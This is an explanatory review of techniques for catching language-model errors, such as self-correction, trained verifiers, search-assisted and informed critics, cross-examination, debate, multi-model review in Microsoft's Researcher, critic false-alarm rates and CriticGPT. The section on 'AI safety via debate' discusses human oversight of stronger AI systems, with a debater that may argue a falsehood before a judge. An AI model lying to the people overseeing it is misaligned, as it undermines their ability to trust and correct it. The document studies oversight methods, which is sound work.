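The size of the loss depended on the model and the wording of the prompt. Asking a model to report "any serious problems" can push it to find some. When Huang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its score after two rounds fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA, a drop of one question on each 200-question test. Self-correction seems to have seriously hurt the weaker models without helping the stronger one.

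Huang and colleagues found another reason to doubt the earlier successes of self-correction. In a task that required sentences to include given concepts, it had seemed to help because the review prompt explained the requirements better than the first prompt did. With a full explanation in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

These results are compatible with those for Chain-of-Verification. Huang and colleagues left the first answer in view and asked for a general review, whereas Dhuliawala and colleagues hid it and asked specific questions. Deleting a doubtful claim can also improve a biography, but it can't solve a mathematics problem, which still needs an answer. Deletion doesn't fully explain the gains, though, because Chain-of-Verification also raised the share of expected answers that the model found from 38% to 46% on a set of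 short factual questions.

### Training a model to check itself

The models in those experiments date from 2023. Newer reasoning models often check their work before they answer, but these checks may achieve little. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "self-correction blind spot" in language models, and *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most such checks had little effect on the final answer.

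Chen and colleagues tested whether training could improve the checking. They trained some copies of a model to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge whether the model's own solutions were correct. They then measured how accurately each copy judged solutions written by a different model:

| Qwen2.5 model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
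| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve problems didn't make the two smaller models much better at checking, and it made one of them worse. But for the largest model, both kinds of training worked almost equally well. The evidence that solving and checking are separate skills therefore comes mainly from very small models.

More surprisingly, training models only to check also made them better at solving problems. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the largest model solved 38.4% of the problems after learning to check and 38.9% after learning to solve, and the version that learned to check used only about a quarter as many tokens. The two smaller models solved slightly more problems after learning to check than after learning to solve.

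This is good evidence that checking can improve with training, but the training used outside evidence. A program compared each solution with the answer key to determine whether the model had judged it correctly. Chen and colleagues also discarded every problem on which all of the model's attempts were wrong. That makes training more efficient, but it leaves out the errors the model makes every time, which self-critique most needs to catch.

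*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learned checker can greatly improve even a weak generator, provided the generator sometimes produces a correct next step. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the generator gets each one right 20% of the time. Alone, it produces a correct solution about once in ten million attempts. With a perfect checker and up to 20 tries per step, it succeeds 89% of the time.

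If a checker accepts 5% of the wrong steps, the success rate falls to about 15%. If it instead rejects half of the correct steps, 40 tries per step bring the rate back to 86%. Balcan and colleagues therefore put more weight on catching wrong steps than on accepting correct ones.

That priority depends on what happens after an objection. In their setting, the generator tries again and the checker examines the new attempt. When a model revises a finished text, a false alarm can lead it to replace a correct claim with a wrong one, and the replacement may go unchecked. Their checker also has to learn from an expert's verdicts or from supplied correct solutions, so it too depends on outside knowledge.

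The same is true of a method from Meta for general text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model to judge a small model's writing during early training and reported a 36.2% relative improvement in factuality. To check factual accuracy, the judge compared the small model's text with a human-written continuation that the judge's instructions described as accurate. If the human text dated an event to 1913, the judge would have reason to reject text that dated it to 1911.

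### Letting the critic look things up

A search engine can give the critic evidence while it checks a draft. *CRITIC* (2023) describes a loop in which the model writes an answer, checks it with outside tools and writes a critique based on the results. The model then revises the answer and repeats the process until it judges the answer correct or reaches a fixed number of rounds. The method requires no special training because examples in the prompt show the model what to do.

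For the Curie biography, the model might search for "Marie Curie Nobel Prize in Chemistry year", find a page that gives 1911, and detect that the draft gives 1913. Searching can correct slips and also firm false beliefs, which rereading does not reliably correct. The model still has to choose the right claim to look up and trust the page over its memory. If it has such high confidence in 1913 that it never searches for the year, the error will remain.

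When a model can look things up, checking a claim also becomes easier than producing it, because the model only has to compare two texts for agreement rather than recall a detail such as a year.

### Critics with and without the source

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much the evidence itself contributes. They tested the same critic, using the same instructions, with the material that the output had to respect (informed) and without it (blind).

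In one example, someone asked what it usually costs to build a second storey onto a house. The generator had three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. The blind critic examined this reply three times and found nothing wrong. When given the passages, the same critic objected because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

The blind critic fails in this example mainly because it can't see the passages, rather than because it lacks ability. Suppose the generator gives the same reply in two cases, one where the passages contain nothing about cost and one where they include the price range. The reply is right in the first case and wrong in the second, but the blind critic receives the same text in both, so whichever verdict it gives will be wrong in one of them.

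The measurements fit this argument. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as critics on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, the collection used to test Hallucination Self-Play. The critics' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source documents, where 50% is chance, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. The most expensive critic cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but price affected accuracy very little compared with access to the documents.

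These figures measure faithfulness to a given document, so they overstate what a blind critic would miss when checking facts. Even a critic that knew every fact would misjudge the faithfulness of true claims that the document doesn't mention. When checking whether Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911, the critic can use its memory as evidence, though its memory isn't always reliable.

HaluEval, another dataset that Kumar and colleagues used, is closer to ordinary fact-checking because its questions have known answers. The blind critic saw the question and could draw on memory, which helped, but it scored only 64.5%, compared with 85.2% for a critic that also saw the supporting facts.

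Relying on memory could also mislead the critic. The blind critic wrongly rejected 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the critic to form its own answer and reject anything that differed. The two prompts were also worded differently, so this explanation is uncertain, but one would expect a critic with a firm false belief to behave this way.

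### The evidence has to be the right evidence

Material that only looks relevant can make a critic less reliable. When Kumar and colleagues gave the critic a document that belonged to a different question, it raised more false alarms than it did with no document.

A correct reference answer can also make a critic less accurate. On news summaries, access to the article raised the critic's balanced accuracy from 56.5% to 76.9%, but adding a good human-written summary lowered it to 61.8%. Two good summaries of the same article can mention different facts, and the critic seems to have treated facts missing from the human summary as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single correct answer. A reference biography of Curie would be a poor substitute for sources about her, because it would omit many true facts that another biography might include.

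When given only the three source sentences most similar to each claim, about 11% of the text, the critic found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source. This is encouraging for methods such as *CRITIC*, in which a search usually returns short passages. But in this experiment the program already had the relevant source and only had to select sentences from it, which is easier than finding a reliable source on the open web.

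### Acting on a bad critique

A bad critique does no damage if someone reads it and ignores it. To measure what happens when a generator follows the advice, Kumar and colleagues had small models revise their answers after receiving a critique. In another condition, the models received only a request to revise. The main test was IFEval, in which a program checks whether a response meets stated requirements on matters such as length and format. They repeated the experiment on HaluEval and GSM8K:

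| | IFEval | HaluEval questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After advice from a blind critic | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After advice from an informed critic | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After a bare request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After a perfect verdict from the scoring program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the blind critic's advice led the generators to meet 90 requirements they had missed and to break 331 they had met. When asked to revise without advice, the generators fixed 98 and broke 56. In just over half of the 331 cases, the critic had objected to something that was correct. In the rest, the generator broke a requirement while changing something else. In a smaller experiment with three rounds, the share of requirements met fell with each round, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

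The IFEval comparison is a harsh test of the blind critic, which didn't see the instructions that the response was supposed to follow. On GSM8K, it didn't see the mathematics problem. Few people would deploy a critic like that. Kumar and colleagues later ran a more realistic version in which the critic saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements. The share of requirements met still fell by eight points.

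HaluEval is the most relevant test for fact-checking because the blind critic did see the question. The critic's advice lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, while a request to revise without any advice lowered it by 3.0, a difference well within the noise. The experiment shows that revising without evidence can make factual answers worse, but not that a blind critic's advice is worse than no advice.

Asking a generator to revise its answer without giving it a critique isn't a safe alternative either. On GSM8K, this lowered accuracy by 19 points, more than any critic did. Kumar and colleagues suggest that on IFEval a generator can reread its instructions and find what it missed, while on a finished calculation it has nothing new to consult. The informed critic from Gemini could see the GSM8K problem, but its objections were usually wrong and it didn't help either.

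How much the informed critic helped depended on which model played the role. When Kumar and colleagues replaced Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5, informed advice raised accuracy on HaluEval by 15.7 points instead of 1.3, and it raised accuracy on the other two tests as well. Blind advice from Claude still lowered accuracy on all three, though the loss on GSM8K was small enough to be chance. Evidence seems to be necessary for useful advice on these tasks, but the critic also has to use it well.

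The study's broader theory has less support than these comparisons do. Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested 81 predictions they wrote down beforehand, and only 32 met the thresholds they had set. Another 18 went in the opposite direction. They kept the list in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm when they made the predictions. After seeing the main results, they added the runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and those with the detailed requirements hidden, though they repeated both and got similar figures.

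If the evidence is available in advance, giving it to the generator may prevent many errors. In a separate experiment on HaluEval, Llama-3.1-8B answered 32% of questions correctly from memory and 93% with the supporting facts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 45% to 95%. Given facts that belonged to a different question, both models answered only about 20% correctly, so a generator, like a critic, needs the right evidence. Even with the right facts, the models got 5% to 7% of answers wrong, so a critic could still be useful.

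## Cross-examination, debate and review by a second model

A second model can check the first by questioning it about a claim and looking for contradictions, arguing against it in front of a judge, or editing its draft. In some of the best-known systems the models work toward a shared goal, although descriptions of these methods often use adversarial terms. The second model may also offer another opinion without any new evidence.

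### Questioning the generator

Lawyers cross-examine witnesses hoping that a false statement will contradict something else the witness says. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to language models. A critic, which the paper calls the examiner, questions the generator about a claim and then decides whether the claim is correct. Neither can look anything up, and the same model can play both roles under different instructions.

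For the last sentence of the Curie biography, an examination might go like this:

1. The program gives the examiner the claim that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1913 and asks for questions that would test it. The examiner asks when she won the prize, how many years separated her two Nobel Prizes, and who won the chemistry prize in 1913. The program puts these questions to the generator one at a time.
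2. The generator answers "1913", "ten" and "Alfred Werner". The last answer doesn't fit the claim, so the examiner asks whether Werner shared the prize. The generator replies that he won it alone. Such follow-up questions continue until the examiner has no more, for up to five rounds.
3. The examiner gives its verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". If it commits to neither, the claim counts as rejected.

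In this example, the generator consistently answers 1913 when asked directly. Chain-of-Verification, which also tests a draft with questions, would probably get the same wrong year if it asked only for the date. The examiner can still find the error by asking about a related fact, because the generator's correct answer would contradict 1913.

The two models are only partly adversarial. As examiner, GPT-3 was told to prove the claim wrong, but ChatGPT was told only to verify it. The generator is not told to defend its claim and is not rewarded if the examiner accepts it.

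### What cross-examination caught

Cohen and colleagues used four collections of short factual questions. LAMA and PopQA cover simple facts about people, places and works, TriviaQA consists of trivia, and Natural Questions comes from real users' queries. They took 1,000 questions from each and measured how well the examiner found false answers. These are the F1 scores, in percent, when GPT-3 played both roles:

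| Method | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask "Are you sure?" | 28.9 | 31.8 | 32.3 | 34.8 |
| Allow "I don't know" as an answer | 42.5 | 46.7 | 52.0 | 43.7 |
| The same, with examples | 56.2 | 60.1 | 63.2 | 50.6 |
| Use the probability of the answer's tokens | 53.2 | 53.9 | 63.4 | 64.9 |
| Cross-examine once | 74.1 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 72.2 |
| Cross-examine three times, take the majority | 79.3 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 76.4 |
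| Reject every claim (calculated) | 33.6 | 41.0 | 66.6 | 71.9 |

Asking GPT-3 whether it was sure caught about a fifth of its false claims. A single cross-examination caught about two thirds, and between 70% and 82% of the claims it flagged were false. ChatGPT did better, with an F1 of 85.4 on PopQA after three cross-examinations, compared with 65.2 for the best alternative.

A critic can get a high F1 by rejecting every claim when most claims are false, so these scores need careful reading. The last row of the table gives the score for rejecting everything, calculated from the share of GPT-3's claims that were false, which was 20% on LAMA and 56% on PopQA. On PopQA, rejecting everything would score almost as well as one cross-examination. When ChatGPT examined LLaMA-7B, a small model that got three quarters of its PopQA answers wrong, even the majority verdict of three examinations scored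 82.5, while rejecting everything would have scored about 86.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem. The published precision and recall give a balanced accuracy of about 83% for GPT-3 on LAMA and 80% on TriviaQA, but only about 70% on the other two datasets. Cross-examination therefore detects errors, but F1 overstates its reliability on the harder questions.

Cohen and colleagues also conclude that the follow-up questions matter a great deal, because F1 on Natural Questions fell from 78.0 to 68.3 without them. But the 78.0 comes from three examinations. A single examination with follow-up questions scored 68.5, so the questions added only 0.2 points on that dataset, and at most 3.9 points on any of the four. Most of the improvement came from repeating the examination and taking a vote. The follow-up questions did make the three examinations differ, though varying the first questions might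 have done the same.

The examiner asked six or seven questions per claim on average. Examining each of the ten claims in the Curie biography three times would take about 200 questions and produce verdicts but no corrections.

### False beliefs that fit together

Cross-examination assumes that a false claim conflicts with other things the model will say. Suppose the examiner asks four questions related to the date, and each of the generator's answers has a 30% chance of contradicting its claim. If the answers are independent, at least one contradiction appears in 76% of examinations (1 − 0.7⁴). But if the generator learned the wrong date from a biography whose other details also fit 1913, it may never contradict itself.

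More questions also produce more false alarms. If the claim is true but the generator gets 5% of the answers wrong, four questions produce at least one contradiction 19% of the time. The examiner then has to work out, without a source to consult, which of the conflicting statements is false.

Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations, half of which had ended in a wrong verdict. The generator had answered some questions incorrectly in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, and in 45% of the cases where the examiner rejected a correct one. These percentages are rough because they come from only 48 examinations. The researchers suspect that many of the missed errors belonged to sets of false beliefs that were consistent with each other.

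In one examination, the generator wrote that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. When asked how many vertices an octahedron has, it again answered eight and added that three edges meet at each. This correctly describes a cube, so the model seems to have substituted one shape for the other. Its answers to further questions about edges and vertices might therefore all have agreed with each other.

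Another experiment used falsehoods that the model probably didn't believe. Cohen and colleagues told GPT-3 to give false answers on purpose and then had it examine them:

| Share of false claims rejected | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's own mistakes | 69.9% | 64.6% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| Falsehoods written on request | 65.7% | 98.4% | 89.9% | 83.1% |

On three of the four collections, the deliberate falsehoods were much easier to catch. This fits the premise, since a model that can produce the right answer is likely to reveal it under questioning. Some of the falsehoods were also absurd, such as one by ChatGPT that placed Fontenay in Antarctica, and an examiner could reject those without questioning. Ordinary factual errors are harder to catch because the generator may have learned them as fact and they usually sound plausible.

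### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and that model wins while the other loses.

The proposal is a training method, so it changes the models' weights. The models play against copies of themselves and learn from the judge's decisions. After training, a model can answer questions without a debate, because the training is supposed to have made honesty its best strategy.

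Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. One of their examples concerns prime numbers. Suppose a model states how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (about a million). The judge can't check a million numbers, but the model must also say how many of those primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the opponent says which. That half is divided in the same way, and after 20 divisions the dispute concerns a single number, which the judge can check.

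Irving and colleagues show that debate between ideal players would let a judge limited to fast calculations settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who examines a single model's answer directly can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. The researchers present this comparison as an analogy, not a prediction about real models and human judges.

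Wu and colleagues apply a one-step version of the same reasoning in their training game for biographies, since one false claim is enough to show that a biography contains an error.

The date of Curie's prize can't be divided into smaller questions that a judge could answer unaided. If one model argues for 1911 and the other for 1913, a judge without a source has to choose the more persuasive one. Irving and colleagues compare this limit to debating the result of a coin toss when nobody reveals the coin. Debate becomes useful if the models can show the judge passages from documents the judge knows are genuine. The honest model can then quote the Nobel records, and its opponent should struggle to find equally good evidence for 1913.

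Irving and colleagues' one experiment had this kind of guarantee. The judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from only a few pixels, and the two debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This is good evidence that opponents can select useful information for a limited judge. The experiment didn't test whether a person would side with the honest model in a verbal argument, which they left to later experiments.

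### Models that read each other's answers

Researchers also use "debate" for a more cooperative procedure in which models try to reach agreement. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of ChatGPT answer the same question. Each copy then read the others' answers and wrote a new one, and this step could be repeated for several rounds. There was no judge or winner, and no copy had a side to defend. In one version, each copy was instructed to treat the other answers as "additional advice".

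Du and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists, which they compared with reference lists of facts, and on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They used three copies and two rounds:

| Method | Biographies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 63.9 ± 4.8 |
| One copy reviews its own answer | 68.3 ± 2.9 | 57.7 ± 5.0 |
| Three copies read each other's answers | 73.8 ± 2.3 | 71.1 ± 4.6 |

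The gain on biographies is large compared with the margins of error. The MMLU result is less certain because its margins are almost five points, as expected from a test of about 100 questions. Self-review lowered the MMLU score, in line with Huang and colleagues' finding that models can make their answers worse by reviewing them.

Du and colleagues observed that the copies tended to disagree about facts they were unsure of and then left those facts out. If two copies date Curie's chemistry prize to 1911 and the third to 1913, the third will probably change its answer or all three will drop the year. But if two copies start with 1913, the same process can spread the mistake to the third.

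In mathematics, the copies can check each other's steps, which they can't do with a remembered date. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy guessed a total of 225 by trial and error, while the other calculated 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. After reading the calculation, the first copy changed its answer to 560 and then to 595. Du and colleagues also found cases in which every copy was wrong at first and the group still reached the right answer, which is plausible when the copies can check each other's work.

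The copies also tended to agree with each other readily. Instructions that made them slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers. Some resistance seems to help even when the models have the same goal, perhaps because a copy with the right answer is less likely to abandon it.

### Debate compared with a vote

A simpler way to combine several answers is to take the most common one. Du and colleagues compared debate with such a vote on reasoning problems:

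| Method | Arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 77.0 ± 4.2 |
| Majority of three answers | 69.0 ± 4.6 | 81.0 ± 3.9 |
| Debate among three copies | 81.8 ± 2.3 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |

Debate was clearly better than the vote on arithmetic, but on school mathematics its lead was about the size of the margins of error. Debate also used more computation. The vote used three answers, while debate used at least six, and the copies had to read one another's work before writing the later ones.

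More votes could have raised the score, but probably by less than if the answers were independent, because copies of one model often fail on the same problems. On school mathematics, three votes raised the score from 77% to 81%. With independent errors, it would have risen to about 87%. More votes might therefore have closed only part of the gap with debate.

Du and colleagues did not include a vote in their factual tests. A vote would have been easy on MMLU, where each answer is a letter. For biographies, a program could have compared the drafts and kept the claims that appeared in most of them. Without that comparison, the cause of the 7.8-point gain is unclear. The biographies may have improved because the copies weighed each other's statements, or simply because disagreement showed which facts were unreliable. In the second case, a vote would provide the same benefit without debate.

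### A reviewer that edits the draft

The best-documented commercial example of review is Critique, a feature of Microsoft's Researcher. Researcher is an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches the web and a user's work files and then writes a report with citations. With Critique, one of OpenAI's GPT models plans the work, does the searching and writes a draft, and Anthropic's Claude reviews it. gauravanand (2026), in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, announced the feature on Microsoft's blog in March 2026 and described what the reviewer checks:

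- whether the sources are reputable and suit the subject
- whether the report fully covers the user's request
- whether every key claim rests on a reliable source with a precise citation

Claude then acts as GPT's editor and writes the improved report itself. GPT can't respond to its objections, and the announcement doesn't mention a validator to rule on them. If Claude objects to a correct claim, it may introduce an error into the final report.

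Suppose a draft dates Curie's chemistry prize to 1913 and cites a history blog. The reviewer could reject the blog as a weak source, or notice that the cited page says 1911. But if a reputable page gives the wrong date, the claim passes the citation check. Microsoft attributes the improvement in citations mainly to better use of sources the system had already found, so the reviewer seems to depend heavily on GPT's search.

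Researcher also has a mode called Council, in which an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model write separate reports. A third model summarises where the reports agree and differ. The first two models don't revise their reports in response to each other, so the user can see a disagreement that a joint draft might have hidden.

### The seven-point lead on DRACO

Microsoft tested Critique on a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues (2026) introduced in *DRACO*. It consists of 100 research tasks in ten fields, adapted from requests that users had made to Perplexity's research agent. Human experts, with help from a language model, wrote about 39 criteria for each task. Another language model judges whether a report meets each criterion:

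score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of the positive criteria

The program sets negative scores to zero. Suppose a task about Curie gives 10 points for dating the chemistry prize to 1911, 10 for naming her physics co-winners and 5 for citing the Nobel records, and subtracts 10 for unsupported claims. If a report gets the date and the citation right but leaves out the co-winners and contains an unsupported claim, it scores (10 + 5 − 10) / 25, or 20%.

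Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in Zhong and colleagues' paper, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6. The standard error was 1.90, so the lead is unlikely to be chance, and a 95% interval would run from about 3 to 11 points. The absolute scores depend heavily on which model acts as judge:

| System | Judged by Gemini 3 Pro | Judged by GPT-5.2 |
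|---|---|---|
| Researcher with Critique | – | about 57.4 |
| Perplexity Deep Research, Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5 | 50.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 59.8 | 42.7 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0 | 37.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research, o3 | 52.1 | 31.7 |

Microsoft used GPT-5.2 as the judge, the strictest of the three that Zhong and colleagues tried. Researcher's 57.4 comes from adding its published lead to Perplexity's score under the same judge. Comparing it with Perplexity's better-known 70.5 would wrongly suggest that Researcher had done worse.

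Even a fair comparison between the two products can't show what the reviewer contributed, because the products also differ in their search tools, instructions and models. In the table, Perplexity's agent beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.7 points under GPT-5.2, although both used the same model. The software around a model can therefore make a bigger difference than Researcher's lead over Perplexity.

Another concern is that Perplexity is both author and leading competitor. The tasks came from its own users, which may suit its product, but other choices worked against it. Zhong and colleagues chose requests that had gone badly for those users, and they sent a rubric back for revision if Perplexity's agent scored above 90% on it.

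### Researcher with and without Critique

Microsoft did also compare Researcher with and without the reviewer, again with GPT-5.2 as judge. This is much better evidence about the critic:

| Part of the DRACO score | Gain with Critique |
|---|---|
| Breadth and depth of analysis | +3.33 |
| Presentation | +3.04 |
| Factual accuracy | +2.58 |

Citation quality also improved, and gauravanand describes all the gains as statistically significant. By subject, the improvement was significant in eight of the ten fields. If the gains are percentage points on each part of the score, as in Zhong and colleagues' tables, Critique probably raised the overall score by around three points, unless citations improved far more than the rest. That would be less than half the lead over Perplexity.

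Critique adds a second round of work and gives it to a model from another company. Either change could explain the gain, because the comparison didn't test them separately. Having GPT review its own draft with the same instructions would show whether the second model matters. Having Claude write the whole report would show whether the improvement simply came from using Claude.

The gain in factual accuracy that Microsoft reports also doesn't establish that Critique reduces the share of false claims in a report. gauravanand takes the gain as a sign that Critique challenges weak claims and makes reports more precise, but DRACO's measure is closer to a count of required facts than to factual precision. Of the 20.5 factual criteria in an average DRACO task, 20.1 reward a report for stating a particular fact, and only 0.4 penalise it. A report that dates Curie's prize to 1913 generally loses the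 same points as one that omits the year. A reviewer can therefore raise the score by adding missing facts, but removing a false claim usually doesn't raise it.

Critique has been available in preview since March 2026. Microsoft's *Critique in Researcher* (2026), a roadmap entry last updated in August, lists it as in development, with general release planned for December 2026. Until then, users need to belong to Microsoft's early-access programme, and their organisation has to allow Anthropic's models. Critique originally ran by default, as Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes, but according to Microsoft's newer instructions, users select it from a menu.

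### Asking a second chatbot

Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reports that British business leaders are doing a simpler version of this by hand, using one AI tool to check the facts in another's output. In a survey by the research company GWI, 56% of such leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading, and 26% reported financial losses.

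These figures don't show whether cross-checking prevents such mistakes. That depends on how people do it. A second chatbot that searches the web can compare the Curie biography with a reliable page, while one that doesn't search can use only what it learned in training. The wording of the request matters too. Dhuliawala and colleagues' results suggest that asking when Curie won the chemistry prize is a better test than asking whether she won it in 1913. Agreement between the two chatbots is less reassuring the more they tend to make the same mistakes.

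## How often critics are wrong

Suppose a text contains 100 claims, 10 of them false, and a critic objects to 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. It objects to 17 claims in total, of which 8 are false and 9 are true. It accepts the other 83, of which 2 are false.

The claims that pass are now more reliable, since 2.4% of them are false instead of 10%. But more than half of the critic's objections are wrong, so a program that deleted every claim the critic objected to would remove 8 false claims and 9 true ones.

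A critic's precision falls as errors become rarer, even if the critic stays the same. These are the results for 1,000 claims from this generator and 1,000 from a better one that makes only 1 false claim in 100:

| | 10% of claims false | 1% of claims false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 80 | 8 |
| True claims wrongly flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 7.5% |
| Errors among the claims that pass | 20 of 830 | 2 of 893 |

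The odds that an alarm is right depend on the generator as well as the critic:

(false claims / true claims) × (catch rate / false-alarm rate)

This critic's catch rate is 8 times its false-alarm rate, so the odds that a flag is correct are 8 to 9 with the weaker generator and 8 to 99 with the better one. For half its flags on the better generator to be correct, the critic would have to lower its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.8%. It may also catch a smaller share of the better generator's errors, because a better generator probably makes fewer mistakes that are easy to catch.

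### Error rates on factual text

Tests of critics often contain as many false claims as true ones, which hides how often objections would be wrong if false claims were rare. Kumar and colleagues used a balanced sample from LLM-AggreFact. Their main critic wrongly objected to 15% of the supported claims when it had the source document and 43% when it did not. Its balanced accuracy with the document implies that it caught about 70% of the unsupported claims, so more than four fifths of its objections were right. At the same rates, about a third would be right if 10% of the claims were unsupported, and fewer than one in twenty if 1% were.

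Some critics make the opposite mistake and miss real problems. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models notice false premises in requests for recommendations. The 11 models noticed a false premise 49% of the time when there was one, and claimed to find one in only 24 of 4,400 responses (0.55%) to requests without one. At those rates, almost half of their claims would be right even if only 1 request in 100 had a false premise. These results may differ from Kumar and colleagues' because those critics were told to look for defects, while *RPCBench* measures whether models point out a problem without being asked.

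Training can make a critic better at detecting a narrow kind of error. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes a small critic trained to detect answers that misquote data from a table. Its F1 was 78.2%, compared with 69.5% for the same kind of model without that training. Half of the 3,600 test passages contained an error, so a critic that objected to every passage would have an F1 of 67%, slightly below the untrained model's.

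False alarms also distort the scores that critics give to generators. In the opening example, the critic flags 17% of the weaker generator's claims and 10.7% of the better one's, so a tenfold improvement looks like a modest one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

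For the weaker generator this gives (17 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 10%, which is right. But the correction needs accurate error rates for the critic, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that these can differ between the models being compared. Suppose one generator gets 3% of its claims wrong and another gets 1% wrong, but the second has an unusual style that raises the critic's false-alarm rate from 10% to 12%. If the correction uses 10% for both, it gives 3% for the first and 3.8% for the second, which ranks them in the wrong order.

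### CriticGPT

CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model, is the best-documented early critic of this kind. It looks for bugs in code that ChatGPT has written and comments on the lines it considers faulty. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained it:

1. A contractor edits a subtle bug into a program by ChatGPT and writes an explanation of it, as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI asked contractors to use bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts.
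2. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered program.
3. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

The inserted bugs made critiques easier to rank, because the contractor already knew what a good critique should mention. Without a known bug, contractors often disagreed about which critique was better, and critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse.

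McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs. For bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The second test is more realistic, but it includes only bugs that a person had already caught, so it leaves out the ones that people tend to miss.

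CriticGPT also invented more problems than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false or trivial complaints. They could adjust this balance without retraining the model. A program generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest total of the reward model's score and a bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus produced critiques that caught more real bugs but also reported more bugs that did not exist. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT.

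When a person edited CriticGPT's critique, the result was about as thorough as CriticGPT's own critiques and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques by people working alone. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that reviewers with CriticGPT's help outperformed reviewers without it 60% of the time. That is no higher than CriticGPT's own 63%, so the person helped mainly by removing false complaints.

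McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT on code but also tested it on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors confirmed that the answer was seriously flawed and gave it a much lower rating in 24% of cases. A second rater working without a critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. CriticGPT was therefore good at locating bad answers, but about three quarters of its reports did not lead to a much lower rating, which is unsurprising when errors are rare. The 24% may also be too high, since the contractors had read the critique and it could have persuaded them.

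Critiques by an early version of CriticGPT did not significantly help contractors who had twenty minutes to choose between a correct and a faulty program for a difficult competition problem. McAleese and colleagues had sampled many programs to find faulty ones that looked correct, but gave the critic only one attempt at each.

### Rare errors in long documents

The base-rate problem is especially severe in scientific papers, because a paper may make hundreds of claims and contain a single serious error. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its complaints matched an acknowledged error. These rates imply that o3 made roughly 300 complaints to find 19 errors.

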